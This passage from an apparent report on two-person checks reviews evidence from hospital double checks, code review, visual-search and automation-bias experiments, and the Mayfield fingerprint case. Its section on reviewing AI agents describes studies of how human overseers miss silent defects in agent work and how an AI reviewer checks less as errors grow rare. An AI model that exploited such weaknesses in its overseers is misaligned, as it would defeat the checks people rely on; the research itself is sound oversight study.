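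Part of the shortfall seems to come from social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing a task. Less experienced nurses detected 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Adding a second check thus weakened the first, an effect left out of the simple calculation, which treats the two checkers' misses as independent.

### Why the wards and the simulations differ

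Researchers running a simulation choose errors that a check could catch, but many errors on a ward fall outside the check. A nurse can set the wrong infusion rate on a pump after a colleague has correctly approved the syringe. Two nurses who both misunderstand the mixing instructions will make the same mistake. One English safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that checks may cover a drug's preparation but not the rate on the pump. The 72 errors per 100 doses in Sydney include errors of both kinds.

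The nurses in the two randomized simulations also knew which kind of check they were supposed to do, and had a colleague available to do it with them. In Douglass's simulation, all 21 pairs assigned to double-check did so. When staff have more freedom, simulated checks look more like those on the wards. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), an exercise with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item completed most often.

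Doing every step of a double check would not catch every error either. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), observers recorded 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although a double check could have caught them. Nurses had checked the step containing the error in 14 of these cases but did not notice it, and had not checked that step in the other 15.

The randomized simulations therefore give a better idea of what a check can do under good conditions, while the Sydney study gives a better idea of what a rule requiring checks achieves on a busy ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks or don't follow the rules for them. The reasons included interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Reminders, training and barcode-based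 audits improved adherence, but the evidence was limited. Researchers also often count a check as done if it was recorded, so a reported improvement may only mean that nurses signed for more checks, whether or not they did them.

### Which checks are worth keeping

ISMP replied to Koyama's review in September 2019, soon after the review appeared online. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that most of the studies tested checks on broad groups of drugs and rarely ensured that the checks were independent. ISMP recommends independent checks only for selected tasks, patients and drugs where an error could be especially harmful. With fewer checks to do, nurses would have more time to do each one properly.

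This is a reasonable objection, but ISMP overstates the evidence when it adds that all seven studies comparing errors favoured double-checking. In one of them, at 12 rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check. These numbers are too small to show that double-checking was worse, but they don't favour it. Koyama and colleagues counted Douglass's simulation as finding no significant association, whereas ISMP counted it as favourable, mainly because every pair caught the wrong vial.

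ISMP's more useful advice is about what the second person should check. A barcode scanner is better at confirming that the drug and patient match, while a second nurse may be better at noticing a wrongly programmed pump or a tube connected to the wrong line. In ISMP's example, several people and a computer have already calculated a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. Another nurse could recalculate it, but would do better to check whether this is the correct day of the treatment cycle, which nobody else may have done. Specific instructions also help. In a simulation ISMP cites, second nurses detected 15 percent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 percent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

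Some evidence counts against even selective checks. An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring independent double checks for high-risk drugs, the drugs for which ISMP's case is strongest. A single check took 1.9 minutes, compared with 9.7 for a double check. Reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly over 40 months and 37,968 doses. But reported errors are a small share of all errors, and a rare fatal mistake might not show up in the figures for deaths.

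*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, points the other way. The odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs as in units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug, which is hard to explain if fewer checks cause more errors. The units reported their own errors, so some may have reported more because they were better at noticing them.

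Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need a second check. The voluntary checks in Sydney support this. However, nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for one, and in the 2026 simulation less experienced nurses did not benefit from a full independent check. They may still benefit from asking about one thing they are unsure of, but neither study tested this separately.

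English hospitals are preparing to test a version of this idea. Halligan (2025) outlines a five-year research programme that will end with a trial of whether reducing double checks saves money without harming more patients. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasibility study that will precede the trial. Six clinical services in three hospital trusts will make single-checking the default, and their software will no longer require a second signature. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which they prepare and check the drug themselves but ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation.

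## Code review among human programmers

In many software teams, a programmer can't add a change to the shared code until a colleague has approved it. The author of the change is the maker and the reviewer is the checker. Like someone checking a payment, the reviewer works from a record, but this record is unusually complete because it contains the exact code that will run. A reviewer who has doubts can run the code before approving it.

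### From submission to merge

The author makes the change in a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request. Reviewers see the added and deleted lines and the author's description of what the change is for. Automated tests usually run at the same time. Reviewers can comment on individual lines, approve the change or ask for a new version. The author answers the comments or revises the code, and this repeats until the reviewers are satisfied and someone merges the change into the main version.

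A code reviewer starts from the author's finished solution, which influences how the reviewer thinks about the problem. Tests provide separate evidence about what the code does, but the author often writes those too, so the code and the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes optional settings that enforce these steps for projects on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code.

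| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A minimum number of approvals | Merging code that nobody else has approved |
| Approval by a designated code owner | Relying on a reviewer who doesn't know that part of the code |
| Required automated tests | Merging code that fails them |
| Cancelling approvals when the code changes | Adding unreviewed code to an approved pull request |
| Approval of the latest change by someone other than the person who made it | Letting an author slip in a last edit unseen |

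On GitHub, authors can't approve their own pull requests. According to *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, people who assign a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can't approve the resulting pull request either.

By default, the rules don't apply to administrators, who can merge a change without any approval. If a reviewer asks for changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the project can dismiss the objection, unless the project has restricted who can do so. A required test counts as passed if the system skipped it. Since 2021, projects have also been able to require pull requests without requiring reviews, which GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) recommends for tracking changes and running tests. A record that a change went through a pull request therefore doesn't show that anyone else read it.

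### From Fagan's meetings to a single reviewer

Code review was once much more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure called code inspection, in which a group met to go through a program line by line. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) lists its stages as planning, overview, preparation, the meeting, reworking and follow-up. Researchers broadly agree that inspections find defects, but inspections take a lot of time. One study found that a fifth of that time was lost to scheduling.

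Most companies now use a lighter kind of review, without a meeting. Sadowski and colleagues studied it at Google, using records of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter had more than one. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with about 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of projects at AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

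Most changes at Google received no comments apart from the approval. Reviewers may have approved them as a formality, but over a tenth of changes altered only one line, which often leaves little to comment on. As with payment approvals, it is impossible to tell from the records how many faulty changes the reviewers passed.

Sadowski and colleagues also asked 44 developers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed. All 44 considered code review at Google valuable in general, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. However, the employee who introduced review at Google said that its main purpose was to make programmers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a bonus.

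Sadowski and colleagues excluded changes made by automated processes, and the other studies of working teams described here also concern code written by people. These findings may not hold for AI-written pull requests.

### What reviewers comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Of 873 programmers and testers who answered a survey, 44 percent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Another 39 percent put code improvement first, meaning changes that make code more readable or consistent without correcting an error.

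Bacchelli and Bird then classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Code improvements were the largest category, with 165 comments (29 percent). Only 78 comments (14 percent) were about defects, and 65 of these were about logical errors, mostly simple ones such as an overlooked special case. Five of the 570 comments were about security.

Reviewers may write more comments about style because those are easier to write. A senior developer told the researchers about reviewers who had commented on formatting but missed security problems. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and the programmers surveyed thought finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of these respondents, 91 percent said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they typically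 described as deeper.

The 14 percent is the share of comments that concerned defects, not the share of defects that reviewers caught. If the code's authors and their tests had already removed most defects, even perfect reviewers would have had few to report. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out every change that a reviewer approved without comment. The study shows fairly convincingly that reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than defects, but it can't show how many defects they miss.

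### Does more review mean fewer defects?

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for missed defects by counting those that programmers had to fix after a release. They studied four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component of a release, they measured coverage, the share of changes that had gone through review.

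Their counts allow a simple comparison of how many components had at least one defect fixed in the six months after release.

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 13% (1 of 8) | 9% (14 of 162) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) |

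Full coverage was associated with fewer defective components in Qt but not in the other two projects. These raw figures are hard to interpret because a component that many people are changing may have both more defects and more review. McIntosh and colleagues therefore adjusted for factors such as size, earlier defects and the number of occasional authors, and found that higher coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects in two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK.

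They then examined how seriously people had reviewed the components with full coverage. VTK had too few such components to include. In all three remaining releases, components had more defects when reviewers had approved more of the changes without discussion. Changes approved only by their own authors were associated with more defects in Qt 5.0.0, as were hasty reviews in Qt 5.1.0. The largest estimated effect was five additional defects, in Qt 5.0.0 components where at least 84 percent of the changes were approved only by their own authors. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, also linked reviewers' expertise to quality.

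These results have not held up well, though they fit the idea that formal approval catches little. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other factors the models included. Models without review measures explained the defects at least as well. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files that had already had many defects, which would explain why those files went on to have more.

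Krutauz and colleagues mainly compared more thorough reviews with less thorough ones, because Chrome required a review of every change and most Qt components had full review coverage. Their data provide little evidence about what would happen if a project stopped reviewing code, so they do not show that review is useless.

The evidence on review speed and size is also weaker than the usual advice suggests. McIntosh and colleagues called a review hasty if approval came faster than 200 lines an hour, a limit they took from academic research on student programs. They measured the time from submission to approval because nobody records how long a reviewer spends reading. If a reviewer left a change untouched for a day and then approved it in ten seconds, the review would not count as hasty. The common recommendation to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a study of reviews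 at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells code review software.

Sadowski and colleagues cite independent studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes got larger. At Google, the total number of comments rose with the size of the change, but only to a peak of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per 100 lines. Google encourages its developers to make small changes, which seems sensible even without an exact limit, because a reviewer has less to understand, and understanding was the main difficulty at Microsoft.

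### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure a detection rate directly by giving reviewers code with known flaws. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security faults in a small web application that had seven known ones. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding them. Developers who reported more real faults also tended to report more false ones. Some of their apparent skill may therefore have been a greater readiness to object, which in ordinary work would also hold up more good changes.

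These developers knew they were looking for security faults. Reviewers are usually not told to look for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182, and found that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

In their 2021 paper *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested how much a warning could help reviewers. They asked 146 participants, most of them working programmers, to review a change of about 140 lines without telling them that the study was about security. Each participant's change contained one of two flaws, assigned at random. One was SQL injection, a standard textbook example, in which the program inserted a user's text directly into a database query, which could let an attacker add commands. The other let employees buy a negative number of vacation days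 and receive money instead of paying it.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Negative vacation days | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

Both flaws came from a failure to check user input, and neither took much expertise to fix. The reviewers were much better at finding the SQL injection, which they had probably seen before. The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw. Many of the 28 seem to have had the necessary knowledge but not used it. One explained that they had been looking mainly for good programming practices.

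Some of these people might have found the flaw on a second look even without a warning, but that probably doesn't explain much of the improvement. The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants found in the first review, and none of the others reported it in the second. However, people who had been told to find a security flaw may not have bothered to report anything else.

A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem. The researchers randomly divided 150 participants into four groups before they saw the code. One group did an ordinary review. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these also received a checklist. The code change under review had two flaws: it could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method long known to be insecure.

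| Instructions | Private details in log | Insecure password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (7 of 33) |
| Look for security problems | 46% (19 of 41) | 61% (25 of 41) |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% (16 of 35) | 57% (20 of 35) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 46% (19 of 41) | 68% (28 of 41) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the detection rate for the password flaw about threefold, from 21 to 61 percent. Braz and colleagues say that it made detection eight times as likely, but this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. To reach 61 percent without the instruction, a team would need four reviewers whose misses were independent (1 − 0.79⁴). In practice it would probably need more, because reviewers who are all thinking about readability will tend to miss the same security flaw.

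The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. Several people who had the instruction but no checklist said they missed a flaw because they lacked the knowledge to recognize it. A checklist question about password protection doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe. In the ordinary review group, three participants said finding the password flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment.

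The researchers had removed other problems from the code, so they also couldn't tell whether the instruction to look for security flaws made people worse at finding ordinary bugs. A team could avoid that risk by giving different reviewers different things to look for.

These detection rates may not match those in everyday work. Both experiments by Braz and colleagues used volunteers and excluded people who had done little or nothing, which would also exclude anyone who approved the change without reading it. However, the volunteers didn't know the code and wouldn't face the consequences of a mistake. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable than the rates.

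### A project with almost no second reviewer

All these studies involve someone who is available to review the code, but many open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers. For example, xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, for years had essentially one maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept.

From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful changes to the xz project. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions, and two versions published in early 2024 contained a backdoor into computers that used them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on xz, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were unusually slow.

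Jia Tan became both maker and checker without stealing a password, by earning the maintainer's trust through two years of good work. Good work is better evidence of skill than of honesty. A rule against approving one's own changes would have helped only if the project had found an independent person with time to review them.

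## Laboratory experiments on why checkers miss errors

A programmer who approves a faulty change may not understand the code, may have stopped looking closely because most changes are fine, or may expect someone else to find the fault. These causes often occur together, and researchers can't separate them using a working team's records. In a laboratory, researchers can vary one cause and hold the others fixed, although participants are often students doing simple tasks for an hour or two.

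### When errors are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated luggage for target objects. When targets appeared in 1 percent of searches instead of 50 percent, people missed about four times as large a share of them, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later experiment on cancer screening.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which radiologists and American airport security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare.

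The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Players of the video game Airport Scanner looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, the gap suggests a checker who regularly catches common errors may miss an unusual one.

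People may miss rare targets because they give up sooner when nearly every search ends without one, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Some misses are slips, in which people are so used to pressing the "no target" key that they press it too early. They can often correct these slips if the software lets them change their last answer, but an approval that takes effect at once doesn't allow this.

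Mind wandering may explain much of the rest. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of searches for one group and 50 percent for the other. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, how often the T appeared added little to the prediction of misses.

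The researchers could assign people to rare or common targets but not to daydreaming, so it is less certain that mind wandering caused the misses. People who suspected they had missed a target might also have been more willing to admit to daydreaming. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect.

Making people look longer does not seem to solve the problem. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not looked at. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for some targets than for others helped people find rare ones, but a target's frequency mattered more than its reward.

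Adding known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students do 250 searches, a tenth of which contained a target, both with and without 50 extra searches that gave feedback. The extra searches contained many more targets, and doing them helped students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary searches. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. But when students had to look for both a T and an O, they mainly got better at finding the letter that appeared more often in the extra searches. Planted errors might therefore do little to help checkers catch other kinds of error.

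The results also vary between experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of this method also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

A second person helps more when misses are random than when everyone misses the same targets. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024) showed people the same displays twice and found that misses were mostly random, so people had a good chance of finding on the second look what they had missed on the first. They were searching for letters, which everyone knows how to recognize. A second look would help less when the checkers share a misunderstanding, as they did at Citibank.

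### Leaving the work to a partner

Social loafing, which may have weakened the first nurse's check in the 2026 hospital simulation, is easier to measure when a computer records every check. For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people monitor a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. An automatic system made 144 decisions about the plant, and participants could verify each one by opening two sets of measurements. Some participants were solely responsible for these checks. Others believed the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same decisions and that only the pair's combined result would count.

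People working alone verified an average of 112 decisions, while those with a partner verified 85. On average, the two partners in a pair covered 125 different decisions between them. If both had verified as many decisions as people working alone, and had chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137.

The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The automatic system made no mistakes, so the experiment measured how much people checked rather than how many errors they caught.

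Domeinski and colleagues found in 2007 that people with a partner checked less than people working alone, and Manzey and colleagues found the same in 2013. Those with a partner were also more likely to miss failures. But people working alone checked so thoroughly in these experiments that pairs had little room to do better.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people would work harder if they expected feedback on their own performance. People who worked with a partner and expected no feedback found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

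Two people can still find more failures than one, even if each finds 25 percent fewer than they would alone. Suppose someone working alone finds a share d of the failures, and each partner in a pair independently finds 0.75d. The pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75d)², which equals d when d is about 0.89. Below that, the pair should do better than one person, unless the partners tend to miss the same failures. A second checker is therefore least likely to help when the first is already very good.

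People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which people checked a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. If people respond to an AI in the same way, they will check it less closely as it becomes more reliable.

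Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether it matters if the second checker sees the first one's findings. Participants searched 320 images resembling mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. The images contained 36 Es, nine in each quarter of the experiment. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the check was independent, meaning the second checker did not see the first checker's marks. In the second, with 57 people, the check was primed, meaning the second checker saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct in the first three quarters and missing from the last.

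| Who inspected | Targets found out of nine, independent check | Targets found out of nine, primed check (last quarter) | Seconds per image, primed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| First of two | 4.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Second of two | 4.1 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Both combined | 6.4 | 6.1 | 16.0 |

Pairs found far more targets than individuals in both experiments. Pairs who checked independently found 71 percent of the targets, slightly more than the 64 percent expected if each person detected targets at the solo rate and their misses were independent. In the primed experiment, second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone.

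These results are more favourable to primed checks than the hospital studies are. But in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people inspected chemicals while doing two other tasks, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and found fewer faults. Other work may tempt people to rely more on a partner, although the experiments also differed in other ways. The comparison between independent and primed checks is uncertain too, because Cymek tested them in separate experiments with about 20 people per group.

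### Checking after a machine

The partner can also be a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always correct.

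The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without one missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students who had it followed an average of 3.9 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Missing an unannounced event is called an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is called a commission error.

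The students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can improve the combined result while making its user much worse at catching its mistakes. A checker of AI proposals would make a commission error by approving a harmful command, and an omission error by failing to notice that the agent had left out a necessary step.

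Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied the same problem in factory inspection. Their 42 participants looked for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had prepared the marks themselves.

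The pictures contained 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks. The robot marked the first three blocks perfectly but missed five defects in the last. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people checking after the robot found 3.3.

Both groups examined similar areas of the boards, took about the same time, reported similar effort and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working after the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention. If so, a manager who measured only how long checkers looked would have missed the problem.

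The evidence for this effect is modest. The test statistic, Z = −1.83, would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The two groups also differed in more than whether they had a partner. In the first three blocks, people working alone had plenty of defects to find, while those checking after the robot had none. The people checking after the robot may have missed more in the last block because they trusted it, because unmarked defects had been so rare, or because they had less practice at finding them.

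The robot's marks and the human check together found more defects than people working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people left its correct marks in place, the two together found about 94, or 98 percent, compared with about 80 percent for people alone. The robot would be an improvement for a company that wants fewer faulty boards, even though a person checking after it catches fewer of its mistakes than someone working alone would.

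### Do two people resist a wrong recommendation better than one?

If one person follows a wrong instruction from a computer, a colleague might object. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) examined whether crews make fewer such errors than individuals. According to Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the flying task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

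Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had followed wrong instructions at that rate, independently of the other, and either could have stopped the error, pairs would have followed only about 1.8. A benefit that large should have shown up in a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals.

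The experiment doesn't show why the second person failed to help. Skitka did not record who checked what, so co-pilots may have left the monitoring to the pilot, been too busy with arithmetic, or believed the computer too. Students who had just met might also be more reluctant to object than an experienced crew. NASA also found automation bias in a related simulation with professional pilots, but the simulation had no comparison group of pilots working alone.

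Skitka also varied the students' training. Some learned that they could verify the computer's instructions, some learned that they had to, and some learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.8 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.3 |
| Taught about automation bias and told to verify | 2.6 |

Only the training about automation bias made a significant difference, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which, like the warning on Citibank's payment screen, appeared whether or not anything was wrong. It had no significant effect.

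### Reviewing what AI agents produce

A person who alone approves an AI agent's actions has no human partner to leave the work to, but may expect an automated test or a later reviewer to catch mistakes. Rare errors and reliance on a usually correct machine could make even a competent and willing checker less effective. Most participants in these experiments could do the task, and those who checked after the robot said they were trying hard.

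Language models add another difficulty because their wrong proposals can look finished and sensible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, which are faults with no obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the fault, and some saw such evidence but misinterpreted it. More attention might help with the first two problems, but the third also requires understanding what the evidence means.

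Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which helped people find errors faster and feel more confident but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could do harm if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

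These experiments resemble the approval of AI actions more than searching for letters does, but they still leave out much of ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. A participant who has come to evaluate an agent's work probably expects some errors, whereas a programmer with a deadline may not be thinking about them.

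Even a checker who is always attentive may have good reason to check less as an AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer of financial drafts written by AI, so its results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the researchers' model predicted.

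In a separate test, the reviewer caught 32 percent of planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, and an uncaught error wastes 600, so a full check saves time compared with no check only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error (27/600).

Suppose 10 percent of the AI's drafts are wrong. The expected loss without any check is 60 minutes per draft, so the full check is worth the time it takes, and it catches almost every error. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 6 minutes. One lookup would then save about 2 minutes but take 3, so a reviewer who wanted to save time would check nothing and let through about 10 errors in every 1,000 drafts. More errors would get through than at the 10 percent rate, although the total time lost to checking and errors would be lower. If each error wasted 1,000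 hours, the full check would be better than none at any error rate above 0.045 percent.

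## Two people confirming a machine's identification: the Mayfield case and the EU rule

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because it believed his fingerprint was on a bag of detonators connected with the Madrid train bombings. A computer search had listed him as a candidate, one examiner had declared a match and a second had confirmed it, but both examiners were wrong. European Union law will soon require two people to confirm the matches that some identification systems produce, and the Mayfield case shows how much protection such a rule might give.

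### From a list of twenty to an arrest

The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found the bag in a stolen van and circulated images of the fingerprints through Interpol. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed what happened next in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features of one print from the crime scene and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The search program lists up to 20 of the most similar prints in each database, and an examiner, not the program, decides whether any of them match. Green decided that the fourth print on one list matched and, following normal practice, stopped comparing. The print was Mayfield's, on file because police had arrested him as a teenager.

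FBI policy required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey confirmed the match on 19 March, and the FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance that afternoon.

| Who looked | What they did | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Compared the prints | Match |
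| Massey | Verified the match, knowing that a colleague had declared it | Match |
| Wieners | Reviewed the other two examiners' results | Match |
| Two other FBI examiners | Looked briefly and informally | None, but both noticed differences |
| Another unit chief | Checked the format of the report | None |
| Spanish police laboratory | Compared the prints | No match |
| Kenneth Moses, the court's expert | Compared the prints, knowing the FBI's conclusion | Match |

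The FBI told the court in an affidavit that Wieners and Massey had both verified a "100% identification". But Wieners had not done a complete examination of his own, so the affidavit made the evidence look stronger than it was. The two informal examiners were not official verifiers, and both said they didn't have enough time to study the prints. One of them may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

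On 13 April the Spanish laboratory reported a negative result. The FBI laboratory replied within two days that it was "absolutely confident", before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. It then sent Wieners to Madrid to explain the match, and the Spanish laboratory agreed to look again. When reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI feared that Mayfield might flee and arrested him on 6 May.

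On 19 May Moses told the court that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that Spanish police had matched it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose name they had found in documents at the suspects' apartment. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. Wieners told the Inspector General that his "heart sank" when he saw Daoud's print, because it matched a part of the crime-scene print that Mayfield's did not. The FBI had kept its identification even after the Spanish laboratory refused to confirm the match to Mayfield.

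### Look-alikes chosen by a machine

The search program had worked as intended. It finds the prints most similar to the one from the crime scene, so any wrong prints it returns are the ones most likely to fool an examiner. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so every candidate on Green's lists was wrong.

Suppose one person in ten million has a finger similar enough to a particular crime-scene print to mislead an expert. If detectives suspect an innocent person for other reasons, the chance that this person is such a look-alike is one in ten million. But a search of 47 million people would turn up four or five look-alikes on average, and the program would put them near the top of the list. A bigger database makes the search more likely to find the right person, but also adds look-alikes.

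Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications there. All but one involved candidates from computer searches. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't give an error rate, because Smith didn't say how many correct identifications came from such searches.

Green charted 15 points that the crime-scene print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, though Green could not tell exactly what kind of feature several of them were. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. Mayfield's print had led the examiners to expect those features, and they saw them in blurred marks, an error the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. None of the five was among the seven features Green had marked before the search.

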